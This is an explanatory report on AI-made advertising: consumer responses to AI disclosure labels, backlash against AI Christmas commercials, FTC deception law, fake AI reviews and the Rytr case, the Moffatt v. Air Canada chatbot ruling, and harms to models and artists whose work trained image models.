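One explanation is that people take AI as a sign that the company made little effort. Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice tested this in eight studies, using experiments and data from Meta, and published the results in June 2026. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that disclosure led people to see the advertisement as low-effort and to assume that the product was low-quality. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points. The human-made images on Taboola had a rate of only 0.65%, so these advertisements must have started from a much higher rate. Without that starting rate, the fall can't be compared with the 31.5%.

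The penalty was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advertisement emphasised machine efficiency. This supports the effort explanation, because people who buy a handmade mug are paying partly for somebody's time and care, whereas few people buy a phone charger for that reason. A company that advertises its shampoo as a laboratory breakthrough may therefore lose less by disclosing AI than one that advertises its shampoo as handmade in small batches.

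A related explanation is that disclosing AI use makes content seem less authentic. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. A poem about grief suggests that somebody grieved, and readers stop believing that when they learn that a model wrote it. The same could apply to a commercial in which a grandmother describes her family's recipe, but much less to a picture of a bottle on wet stone. In their biometric study, Kerim and colleagues found that labels reduced perceived authenticity more when they used stronger wording about automation or appeared before the advertisement.

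Disclosure may also make people wary. According to the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, people learn over time how advertisers try to influence them, and they become more sceptical when something reminds them of these tactics. On this view, an AI label prompts them to ask why the company used AI and what else it might have made up.

Experiments in *The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* (2025) support the idea that motives matter. The researchers first showed 130 people advertising images for coffee, cosmetic medicine and a public service without revealing who had made them, and found no significant difference in attitudes to AI and human-made images. They then told 79 people whether AI or a person had made an image before showing it to them. Attitudes to human-made images were 0.52 standard deviations higher,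 so the average rating for a human-made image would be higher than about 70% of the ratings for AI images.

In a third experiment, with 209 people, the researchers also gave a reason for using AI. When the reason was to protect privacy, people rated the AI image about as highly as a human-made one. When it was to save money, their trust and intention to buy fell significantly. The reason had a modest influence, explaining about 4% of the variation in responses. Many companies do use AI to save money, so they can't just choose whichever reason sounds best.

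The evidence that people feel cheated is thinner. In a University of Mississippi article (Ole Miss, 2026), researchers said that a generated picture of a hurt or hungry child can leave people feeling tricked, because they are being asked to sympathize with someone who doesn't exist. Even when nothing in the picture looks wrong, the researchers added, people may feel that the marketer took a "shortcut". This explanation overlaps with the others, since someone who thinks a company cut corners will probably also trust it less.

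### When disclosure does little harm

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others), covers two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI, with 440 results from 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably. That difference is small, and results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from strong aversion to a clear preference for AI. The researchers argue that resistance depends on context, is changing quickly and often results from how it is studied. Their figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't measure the penalty for advertisements specifically.

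The best evidence that labels can be harmless is a 2026 test of 900 Americans by the research company MediaScience. Each person watched an AI-made video commercial with no label, a text label in the first three seconds, a text label from the fourth to the sixth second, a text label throughout or an icon throughout. None of the labels significantly changed brand choice, memory, attitude to the brand, liking for the commercial or perceived production quality, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*.

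This test isolates the effect of the label better than the Google campaign does, because it compared AI commercials with and without a label. But many viewers may have missed the label. Marketing Dive reports that even with continuous text, the most effective format, only about half of viewers knew that AI had made the commercial. If the 900 people were split evenly into five groups, each had 180, and the test could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the average in the meta-analysis. MediaScience also ran the study with MediaPet, its own AI video platform, which gives it an interest in finding that labels do no harm.

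The outcome measures differed as well. Study participants watch a commercial because researchers show it to them, while people reading a website can ignore a banner. Labels may therefore reduce clicks without changing what people think of the brand, or the reverse. *The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* cites an experiment by Hanson and colleagues in which drawing attention to AI increased online engagement but worsened attitudes to the advertisement and the brand.

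Disclosures seem to work better when they explain what people and AI each did. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (2026) reports that people who found a disclosure clear about AI's role considered the creative process more credible and liked the advertisement more. The benefit was larger when the company appeared to be responding to outside demands rather than volunteering the information, and when the advertisement showed that it complied with regulations. These results don't show that disclosing the use of AI works better than not disclosing it.

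In a small pilot study at Linnaeus University in Sweden, 18- to 30-year-olds trusted video advertisements "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones, which they called cheap and lazy. MediaCat suggests that companies use this approach to reduce the penalty. But the wording could mislead, because a company could claim "human supervision" when someone had only glanced at the finished video.

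Quality can also outweigh people's negative reaction to AI use. *The Impact of Generative AI Images on Consumer Attitudes in Advertising* cites research on luxury brands by To and colleagues, in which disclosing AI use did less damage when the image was highly creative. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, 29.4% of participants chose the AI's advertisement even though they knew AI had made it.

### What people say and what they do

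Half of American consumers would prefer to do business with brands that don't use generative AI in messages, advertising and content, according to Gartner (2026), which surveyed 1,539 people in October 2025. In a 30-country Ipsos survey, 79% agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, including 40% who agreed strongly (Carmichael, 2025, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). Respondents disagreed about whether AI-made product pictures, reviews and descriptions would raise or lower their trust in a brand.

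Yet many people respond just as well to AI-made content when nobody tells them that AI was used. AI-made images on Taboola got about as many clicks as their human-made counterparts, and unlabelled AI-created advertisements in the Google campaign got more. The survey answers may still have been sincere, because people can't act on a preference if they don't know which advertisements it applies to. They often can't tell. In an Ipsos study described in German Brand Award's *EU AI Act*, only 44% of respondents correctly identified AI-generated advertising.

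What people do once they know that AI was used is a better test of their sincerity, and the evidence on this is mixed. The fall in clicks when advertisements disclose AI use suggests that a fair number of people act on their preference. But ignoring an advertisement requires no sacrifice, and someone who ignores a labelled shampoo advertisement might still buy the shampoo in a shop because it is cheaper than its rivals. So although half the public say they prefer brands that don't use AI, a brand that uses it would not necessarily lose half its customers.

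Survey answers depend heavily on the question. In a March 2025 EMARKETER survey, 44.1% of adults said they liked advertisements more after learning that AI was involved, and fewer than a quarter said they liked them less. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found that 49% viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively and 19% viewed it positively. The contrast is greatest among young people. Almost half of Generation Z liked AI advertisements more in the EMARKETER survey, but 66% of 18- to 29-year-olds took a negative view in Gallup's.

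Opinion may have worsened between the EMARKETER and Gallup surveys. Positive sentiment in online conversations about AI fell from 22% in mid-2025 to 17% in February 2026, according to Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*. The surveys also asked different questions. EMARKETER asked how people felt about advertisements after learning that AI was involved, while Gallup asked about the practice in general, which may bring to mind lost jobs or fake videos.

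Tubefilter's *An AI “perception gap” is separating consumers from brands* (2026) reports a finding from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, that 73% of surveyed consumers said clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or have no effect. This favourable figure also needs care, because it combines two very different answers and up to 27% of respondents might be less likely to buy. Losing even a tenth of its buyers would matter more to a company than the approval of people who would have bought anyway.

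Gallup's more detailed questions show that people object to some uses of AI much more than others. If businesses disclose their use of AI, 75% of Americans accept it for helping employees brainstorm or write early drafts, and 53% accept it for producing the final text, images or videos. But 62% consider it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, even if businesses clearly disclose it.

### Two Christmas controversies

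On 6 December 2025, McDonald's Netherlands released a 45-second Christmas commercial made from AI-generated clips. It removed the video on 9 December after heavy criticism online and told the BBC that the episode was "an important learning" (Cress, 2025, *McDonald's Netherlands pulls AI Christmas ad after backlash*).

People objected to the message of McDonald's Dutch Christmas commercial as well as its use of AI. The commercial called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year", showed Santa stuck in traffic and a cyclist slipping in the snow, and invited viewers to hide in a McDonald's until January. BNN Bloomberg's *Not lovin’ it McDonald’s pulls Dutch AI Christmas ad* (2025) quotes a critic who complained that it was made entirely with AI, looked repulsive and was more cynical about Christmas than the Grinch. In a statement to the news agency AFP, McDonald's addressed the message,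 acknowledging that many of its customers love the season. The same joke made without AI might also have annoyed people, though probably not on the same scale.

Melanie Bridge, chief executive of the production company The Sweetshop Films, defended the commercial by writing that ten people had worked on it full-time for five weeks, far longer than a traditional shoot would take. Emlyn Davies, of another production company, replied that ten people was a tiny number compared with a live-action shoot, and asked about the actors and choir who would have appeared in one. Bridge's defence addressed the suspicion of laziness, but it couldn't answer the objection that AI had replaced performers.

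Coca-Cola changed course more slowly. Its generative AI remake of its well-known commercial "Holidays Are Coming" for Christmas 2025 met a hostile reaction, according to Blake (2026), in *Generative AI Christmas Ad Dropped by Coca-Cola for 2026*. In November 2026 the company launched "Enjoy Joy", a campaign with family and friends taking part in seasonal activities. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, presents this as a move away from AI after the backlash. Coca-Cola's earlier project, in which fans made their own pictures with AI, had been popular. People may be happier to play with the technology themselves than to watch a large company use it for a tradition they are fond of.

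McDonald's lost a Christmas commercial and Coca-Cola replaced its approach, but it is unclear how much their brands were damaged. Online critics are people who felt strongly enough to write, so their comments can't show how many viewers disliked the commercials or bought less as a result. The closest measurements come from ordinary commercials rather than controversial ones. MediaScience found no significant change in attitudes to the brand when viewers saw a label. In the Ipsos test, human-made commercials did more to improve long-term feelings about the brand, although most viewers didn't suspect AI.

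Other companies now use the absence of AI as a selling point. In November 2026, Levi's launched a clay-animation Christmas campaign that celebrates handmade work (Karlovitch, 2026, *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat*). If people reward effort they can see, such campaigns should become more valuable as AI makes polished images cheap to produce.

### Should every AI advertisement carry a label?

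Suppose three shampoo companies each show an advertisement a million times, and the click-through rates from the Google campaign apply. The company that uses AI without disclosing it gets 44,400 clicks, the one that hires a designer gets 37,300, and the one that uses AI and labels it gets 25,600, even though its advertisement may be as good as the first company's. If disclosure is voluntary, the sensible commercial choice is to avoid AI or use it without saying so.

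Companies that don't disclose their use of AI also take a risk, because people may react more strongly if they find out later. But companies will also consider how likely they are to be found out, and the chance is low if most people can't recognise AI. Since July 2026, Google has automatically disclosed AI use in advertisements made with its own generative tools, but companies that use other tools have to declare it themselves, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Requires Disclosure for AI-Generated Content*. Those companies can easily avoid disclosure by saying nothing. Even when AI use is disclosed, the information is in a panel behind a menu, so few viewers are likely to see it. That limits both the penalty for honest companies and the benefit to the public.

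The strongest argument for requiring all companies to disclose their use of AI is that they could no longer gain an advantage by hiding it. Every company using AI would face the same penalty from consumers, and people who care whether AI was used could act on that information. Labels might also lose their stigma once they became common. Labelling only some AI-made advertisements can make things worse, because people who are used to seeing labels may assume that an advertisement without one is human-made.

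This argument depends on enforcement. If regulators can't detect undeclared AI, a universal duty to disclose it still puts companies that obey at a disadvantage to those that don't. A duty that covers every use could also put a label on almost everything, including a photograph in which software removed a speck of dust, and shoppers would then learn very little from the labels.

Opponents also argue that a general AI label, even when truthful, can mislead people into thinking that the product is worse. People in Patil and Rice's research made this assumption when they learned about AI, yet the way a company makes a picture of its shampoo doesn't change the shampoo. Low opinions of AI content make the assumption more likely. Half of American consumers say that generative AI has made content worse, according to a Gartner survey of 307 people reported in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Half of U.S. Consumers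 Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse*.

People may care about more than quality. Some don't want to pay for the replacement of actors and illustrators, just as some shoppers avoid eggs from caged hens even if they taste the same. An AI label gives these people the information they need. Others may reasonably treat cheap advertising as weak evidence of how much a company invests elsewhere, although nobody has shown that companies using AI make worse products.

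A middle position is to label only the uses that could mislead, as the IAB proposed in a voluntary framework in January 2026. IAB Hong Kong's *IAB Releases Industry’s First AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework* lists generated images of real-world events and generated voices of living people describing things that never happened among the uses that need a label. According to The Advertising Club's *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem*, routine production help does not automatically need one. This approach avoids warning people about harmless editing and fits Gallup's finding that people object most to artificial people and voices. However, it lets the advertiser decide what could mislead, and it doesn't address the concerns of people who object to any AI in advertising.

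## When does AI-made marketing deceive?

AI-made marketing can lead shoppers to believe something false about a product, for example that a sandwich contains more meat than it does, or about how a company made the advertisement, for example that an AI-generated picture is a photograph. American consumer law already forbids misleading claims about products, whatever tool the seller uses. It is harder to say whether a company wrongs shoppers when its picture is accurate but they mistake it for a photograph.

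### What counts as deception in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer law in the United States. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The agency doesn't have to show that the advertisement misled anyone. It judges the overall impression, including pictures, so a true sentence in small print may not make up for a false image.

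If a shampoo company generates a picture of a woman whose thin hair has become thick after a week, reasonable shoppers would take it as a claim about what the shampoo does, even if the text doesn't mention thickness. The FTC presumes that claims about a product's effectiveness, safety or cost are material. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration, so a generated picture of a mermaid washing her hair would be safe. It also generally ignores misunderstandings that only a few people would have, such as believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

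The FTC also looks closely before it brings a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because their sellers usually want repeat customers. A deli sandwich fits that description better than a hotel room that someone books once from a picture, so inventing a sea view is probably legally riskier than inventing a layer of cheese.

### Accurate pictures that people mistake for photographs

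The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1965. In a commercial for a Colgate-Palmolive shaving cream, a razor shaved "sandpaper" clean moments after someone applied the cream. The surface was really plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking, so the commercial was also false about the product, but the court set that aside and asked whether the hidden prop would still be deceptive if the cream could do everything viewers saw.

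Colgate argued that buyers care whether a product will look and perform as it did on screen, not how the advertiser made the picture. Justice Harlan, who dissented in part, largely agreed. Television at the time made a white towel look grey and a blue one look sparkling white, so an advertiser might have to film a blue towel to show viewers how a white one really looked. By the same argument, an AI-generated picture that matches the bottle in the shop gives shoppers accurate information, and may be more accurate than a flattering photograph taken under studio lights.

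The majority ruled against Colgate because the commercial led viewers to think they were seeing proof with their own eyes. The judges compared this to hiding that goods are reprocessed. Such goods may be as good as new, but buyers may refuse them, even if their choice is "dictated by caprice". A seller may not deceive them to get around that preference. Actors could still eat mashed potato in place of ice cream, unless the commercial invited viewers to judge the ice cream's texture and colour for themselves.

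On this reasoning, an accurate AI picture deceives people when it serves as evidence. A picture of a shampoo bottle on wet stone isn't evidence of how well the shampoo works, so it hardly matters that nobody photographed the scene. But AI-generated before-and-after pictures of a customer's hair show a test that never took place, which is deceptive even if the shampoo works as well as the pictures suggest.

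A company that says nothing about how it made an accurate picture does its buyers little wrong, though critics can object that people care how an advertisement was made. In the Google beauty campaign, labelled AI advertisements got about a third fewer clicks than unlabelled human-made ones, which suggests that the information affects what people do and is therefore material. But the FTC doesn't consider every omission deceptive, even when consumers would benefit from the missing information. Some people who avoid labelled advertisements may also be assuming, without good reason, that the product is worse. A false claim such as "no AI used" is much harder to defend than silence, because its purpose is to win over people who care whether AI was used.

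### Invented pictures of food

In 2026, many people mocked AI pictures of food. Sataua (2026) reports in *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* that a post about signs outside New York delis and cafés got 2.8 million views. The pictures included croissants with impossibly perfect layers and an affogato with random holes. Mack (2026), in *Appalling AI menu pictures keep going viral*, describes a night market in Hollywood where stall after stall had menu pictures that looked real at first.

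The owners' reasons were mostly practical. Grind & Unwind in San Francisco used AI pictures on a temporary menu while its owners opened their first restaurant and looked after three children under five. A Chicago deli said it was waiting for a sign with real photographs. Larger companies have tried AI pictures too. *Don't just eat slop* (Juniper, 2026) reports that the delivery company Just Eat paused its AI menu pictures in October 2026 after the results included a pint of beer with bacon and egg floating in it.

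Pictures like that one attract attention but deceive hardly anyone. A believable picture of a slightly larger portion is more likely to mislead a customer and less likely to go viral, so online mockery is a poor guide to how much deception there is. Rebecca Tushnet, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Sataua that a picture is unlikely to be deceptive if it shows only the general kind of food a customer will get, but could be if reasonable people would take it as a claim about the food's composition or quality. The lawyer Libby O'Neill added that an AI label "does not correct a false impression about what is actually being sold".

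Pictures matter more on delivery apps, where customers can't see the food or the restaurant before they order. About 38% of delivery-app customers say menu photos influence their choice of restaurant, according to a 2024 DoorDash study cited by Gazetteer SF. 404 Media's *Ghost Kitchens Are Advertising AI-Generated Food on DoorDash and Grubhub* reported that dozens of delivery-only kitchens were promoting dishes with pictures of food that didn't exist. In China, merchants generated pictures and videos of shopfronts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used to Deceive Food Delivery Consumers in China* (2025). Customers may use a shopfront to judge whether the kitchen is clean, so a fake one could mislead them even if the pictures of the food are accurate.

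The best evidence of how customers respond comes from India's two largest delivery platforms, Zomato and Swiggy. Both introduced tools that generate pictures of dishes in late 2023. Zomato banned AI pictures on 18 August 2024, citing complaints that they were misleading, while Swiggy continued to allow them. One Swiggy restaurant advertised its watermelon juice with a picture of a green drink.

Dai, Li and Telang (2026), in *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes*, analysed the purchases of 9,723 customers from March 2024 to February 2025. They compared how orders per restaurant changed on the two platforms after the ban, a method called difference-in-differences. The average Zomato restaurant gained 0.00544 weekly orders relative to Swiggy restaurants, or 10.4% of the 0.0525 weekly orders that the average Swiggy restaurant had received from these customers before the ban. Revenue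 rose by 9.3% on the same basis. First-time customers of a restaurant accounted for about 72% of the extra orders, which fits the idea that customers had been wary of places they knew only from pictures.

Dai and colleagues couldn't observe which restaurants used AI, and they had only two platforms to compare. If either company changed its discounts or advertising around August 2024, the effect would look like a result of the ban. Publicity about the ban may also have attracted customers. Two findings support the researchers' explanation: Zomato's advantage was largest over Swiggy restaurants whose pictures looked most AI-generated, and it largely disappeared for restaurants that used the same pictures on both platforms. But the study measures demand rather than deception, and some customers may dislike AI pictures that are accurate.

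### False claims in product text and customer service

A model can hallucinate details of a product. According to *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC's 2024 complaint against the company behind Rytr, an American AI writing tool, a user entered only the name of a replica canvas handbag. The tool produced a review describing the bag as having an eight-litre capacity and a hard, scratch-resistant shell. The same kind of error in a product description would be a false claim by the shop.

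It is unclear how often shops publish such errors. In the experiment with sponsored books, chatbots that were told to sell made few plainly false claims but many plausible ones that the catalogue couldn't confirm. These unconfirmed claims may be more common than plain errors, and they are harder for a shop to catch because nothing in its data contradicts them.

The best-known decision about a chatbot's false claim is the Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After the death of a grandmother in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within the 90 days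 and didn't get the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He reasoned in four steps:

1. Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt, so it owed a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate.
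2. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.
3. The company hadn't taken reasonable care, and customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, and wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that the decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the case probably didn't involve generative AI. The reasoning would still apply to generative AI, but the standard was reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and limited what it could discuss would have a better defence. Air Canada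 could fix its chatbot by rewriting one answer, but a generative chatbot can make the same mistake in many different wordings.

### AI-written reviews

People can barely tell AI-written product reviews from real ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 reviews are fake and a shopper judges both kinds with that accuracy. She would distrust about 51 of the fake reviews and 443 of the real ones. About 10% of the reviews she distrusted would be fake, roughly the same share as among all the reviews.

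People were too suspicious of positive reviews and particularly likely to believe fake negative ones. A dishonest company might therefore gain more from posting fake negative reviews of a competitor than fake positive reviews of itself. Language models were no better than people at spotting fake reviews, and sometimes worse. They tended to classify most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a model trained specifically to detect fake reviews did well, but other research suggests that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

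*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Training raised other people's accuracy only slightly, to about 55% on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases, because the text alone no longer shows whether a review is genuine. Verification makes each fake review more expensive, though a seller could still pay people to buy the product.

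No reliable estimate exists of how many published reviews AI has written. A 2023 study for the British government, cited by Meng and colleagues, found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, but this includes reviews written by people. According to the FTC's complaint against Rytr, one subscriber used its tool to generate more than 83,000 reviews of moving and packing services, and another generated more than 39,200 reviews of replica designer handbags and watches in a single month. In total, 24 subscribers generated over 10,000 reviews each, 114 generated over 1,000 and 630 generated over 100. That adds up to at least 480,000 reviews from one small company's tool, although the FTC didn't allege that anyone had published them.

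The effect on buyers is also uncertain. Consumer Reports (2024) cites a 2016 survey in which almost half of people who consulted reviews said they always or nearly always did so before buying something new. This shows how much influence fake reviews could have, but not how much AI adds to it. Sellers could already buy false five-star ratings, and a star rating has the same effect whoever wrote the text beneath it. AI mainly makes the text cheaper and more varied, so shops can't catch fakes just by looking for repeated sentences.

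### Fake endorsements

AI can also copy a real person's face or voice so that the person appears to recommend a product. In October 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned his Instagram followers about a video in which an AI version of him promoted a dental plan. It is unclear how common such advertisements are, partly because a convincing copy may be discovered only if the real person hears about it.

The advertisement would deceive people even if the dental plan were excellent, because they would think that someone they trust had recommended it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave false testimonials as an example of this in the Colgate case. A seller who invents a respected person's support deceives people even if everything else the seller says about the product is true.

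AI-generated presenters aren't deceptive in themselves. According to FTC staff guidance, a company may use them, but it breaks the agency's rule on reviews if it has a copy of a celebrity praise a product without the celebrity's permission and reasonable consumers would think the praise was real. An invented presenter can therefore describe a shampoo's ingredients, but it would be deceptive for her to say that the shampoo cured her dandruff, because nobody had that experience.

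### The 2024 rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews that falsely appear to come from a real person, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). The rule has no AI-specific requirements but applies to AI-generated reviews, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Businesses that knowingly break it face penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Finalizes Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). If a court counted each review as a violation, 100 fake reviews could cost a company more than $5 million.

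The FTC's rule on reviews depends on whether the reviewer's experience was real, not on who chose the words, so a customer who has used a product can ask a chatbot to tidy up her review. The FTC's staff also say that ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write.

Under the FTC's rule, shops that only host reviews are not liable for fakes they didn't write or buy, and they have no duty to investigate. This protects small shops from an impossible task, but it also spares large ones that could check reviews against their own sales records. Shoppers can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on how many cases the FTC chooses to bring.

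### Who is responsible when a tool invents a claim?

The company that sells the product is most clearly responsible for deceptive AI-made marketing. It chose to use the tool, it profits from the sale, and it knows the product best. *Moffatt* held a company responsible for its chatbot's answers, and the FTC judges an advertisement by its likely effect on consumers, whoever or whatever wrote it. A platform can also be morally responsible. According to SFist (2025), the catering website Forkable replaced restaurants' real photographs with AI pictures, to the restaurants' displeasure, and later said it had "moved too quickly". It would be unfair to blame the restaurants for those pictures.

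Advertising agencies have a partial excuse for deceptive ads. In the Colgate case, the FTC's order gave the agency a defense if it could show that it neither knew nor had reason to know that the commercial used a prop, because clients often don't tell agencies everything about a product. An agency that generates a picture knows how the picture was made, but it may not know whether the client's sandwiches really look like that, so it should ask. The FTC's staff say that agencies can also be liable if they write or sell fake reviews.

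The Rytr case tested whether the maker of an AI tool is responsible for deception by its users. In its September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rytr gave subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and that its review generator was an unfair practice because it had little or no legitimate use. When a user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review claiming that a dog had a shinier coat and shed less. Commenting on the case, the consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that the success of dishonest practices depends largely on how well the law is enforced. In December 2024 the FTC voted three to two to approve a final order banning Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

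A year later, the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside, following President Trump's instruction to review past decisions that might burden AI innovation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the original order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and explains why the commissioners thought none applied.

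| When a supplier can be liable | Why the FTC said Rytr wasn't |
|---|---|
| It provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself created such material, or that anyone used the reviews |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | People can use the tool honestly, for example to write a first draft |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any illegal use |

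The commissioners also found no evidence of substantial harm to consumers. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and computers, since people can use all of them to write false advertisements.

The FTC was right that its complaint had a serious gap, because a review that nobody publishes can't mislead a shopper. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil doesn't make up details such as the shinier coat. No honest customer needs 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, and Rytr had records of this use, so one can reasonably argue that it should have suspected fraud. The FTC could, for instance, have required Rytr to limit the number of reviews per subscriber instead of banning a tool that some customers may use honestly.

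Fake reviews are still illegal even though the order has been set aside, and a business that publishes them can face penalties under the 2024 rule. But the FTC now has to pursue sellers one at a time. Those sellers can post under thousands of names on many websites, whereas Rytr's records showed which subscribers had generated thousands of reviews.

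## Who else may be wronged: performers, artists, workers and the groups depicted?

Deceptive marketing mainly hurts buyers. But an advertisement whose claims are all true can still wrong the model whose face it copies, the illustrator whose pictures trained the software, the copywriter who no longer gets the job, or the groups it stereotypes or leaves out. The best evidence of lost work concerns freelancers, especially writers. There is also evidence that idealised AI pictures make women less satisfied with their bodies, though apparently no more than pictures of real influencers do.

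### Models who agree to be copied

In 2025 the fashion retailer H&M announced digital copies of 30 human models. It planned to use the copies in place of the models in some social media posts and marketing, with each model's permission, according to the BBC's *H&M to use digital clones of models in ads and social media*. Creative Bloq reports that the models keep the rights to their copies and that H&M pays them for each use.

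*Her features are flawless*, by Allison, reports that a two-page advertisement for the fashion brand Guess in the August 2025 print edition of Vogue showed the first AI-generated model in the magazine's pages, a blonde woman not based on a real person. Guess paid for the space, and small print credited the images to Seraphinne Vallora, an AI marketing agency, according to The Express Tribune's *Vogue ad featuring AI-generated models for Guess campaign prompts mixed reactions* (2025).

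Models have two complaints about this technology. One is that a company could use their likeness in ways they would have refused, such as by making a vegetarian's copy advertise burgers. H&M's approach answers this complaint if the models know what they are agreeing to. A general permission signed years earlier isn't enough, because the model couldn't have foreseen every use. New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since 19 June 2025, therefore requires consent that spells out the scope, purpose, pay and duration of the use. According to Foley & Lardner's *How AI, Digital Doubles, and New Laws Are Rewriting Fashion and Beauty*, several states also protect people's likenesses after death, so a brand that recreates a dead celebrity without the estate's permission could be sued.

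The other complaint is about lost work, which consent and pay don't resolve. Suppose a shop that used to book 20 models scans four of them, with their consent, and makes all its pictures from the copies, paying those four for every use. The four may earn more than before, but the other 16 lose their bookings, and the shop never needed their consent. The plus-size model Felicity Hayward told The Independent that she feared for make-up and hair artists, set designers, assistants and caterers. These people also lose work when digital copies replace a shoot, and they have no likeness to license.

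Consent can also be less free than it looks. A model who refuses a scan may lose bookings to those who accept, so models may individually agree to terms they would have rejected as a group. This is a good argument for negotiating the terms collectively, as actors' unions do.

Seraphinne Vallora replies that it supplements what brands need and does not replace models or photographers, according to Orosa in *Guess Faces Backlash Over AI Models in Vogue Campaign*. That is believable for a small label that could never have afforded a shoot, but less so for Guess, which has hired well-known models for decades. Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026) reports that AI-generated models can cut the cost of pictures for a shopping website by 90% or more compared with a photo shoot. Much of that money would otherwise have gone to the people at the shoot.

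A better reply is that nobody has a right to be hired. Photography took work from fashion illustrators, and few people think photographers wronged them. This largely answers the claim that a brand wrongs each model it doesn't book. But an image model can produce a convincing fashion model only because it learned from pictures of real ones, whereas cameras never depended on illustrators' drawings. The people in those pictures are in a partly similar position to the artists whose work developers used for training.

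### Artists whose work trained the models

Illustrators and photographers complain that developers copied their pictures without asking or paying, and that the resulting software competes with them. Stability AI trained its Stable Diffusion models on captioned pictures from across the web. An advertiser who used Taboola's tool in 2023 therefore benefited from the work of a vast number of people without knowing who they were.

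Defenders of AI training compare it to the way an art student learns from paintings in a museum. They argue that the student owes living painters nothing, even if the student ends up competing with them. Critics reply that developers make actual copies of the works during training, and that no student can produce thousands of pictures an hour.

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about a version of this comparison in June 2025. Both cases depended on fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, how different the new use is from the original and whether it harms the original's market. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use and compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. But he did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated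 books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in very little time. He thought training without permission would often be illegal if the authors could prove that harm.

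Chhabria's reasoning is more convincing for advertising pictures, because companies often buy them to fill a space rather than to get a particular artist's work. A generated picture of a bottle on wet stone can completely replace a stock photograph of the same scene.

The rulings on pictures leave more questions open. In August 2024 a judge allowed a group of artists to pursue copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies, but didn't decide whether training the models was fair use. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that Stable Diffusion doesn't store Getty's photographs and so isn't an illegal copy of them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The court did find limited trademark infringement, because some early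 versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermark. By early 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether training an image model on copyrighted pictures is fair use.

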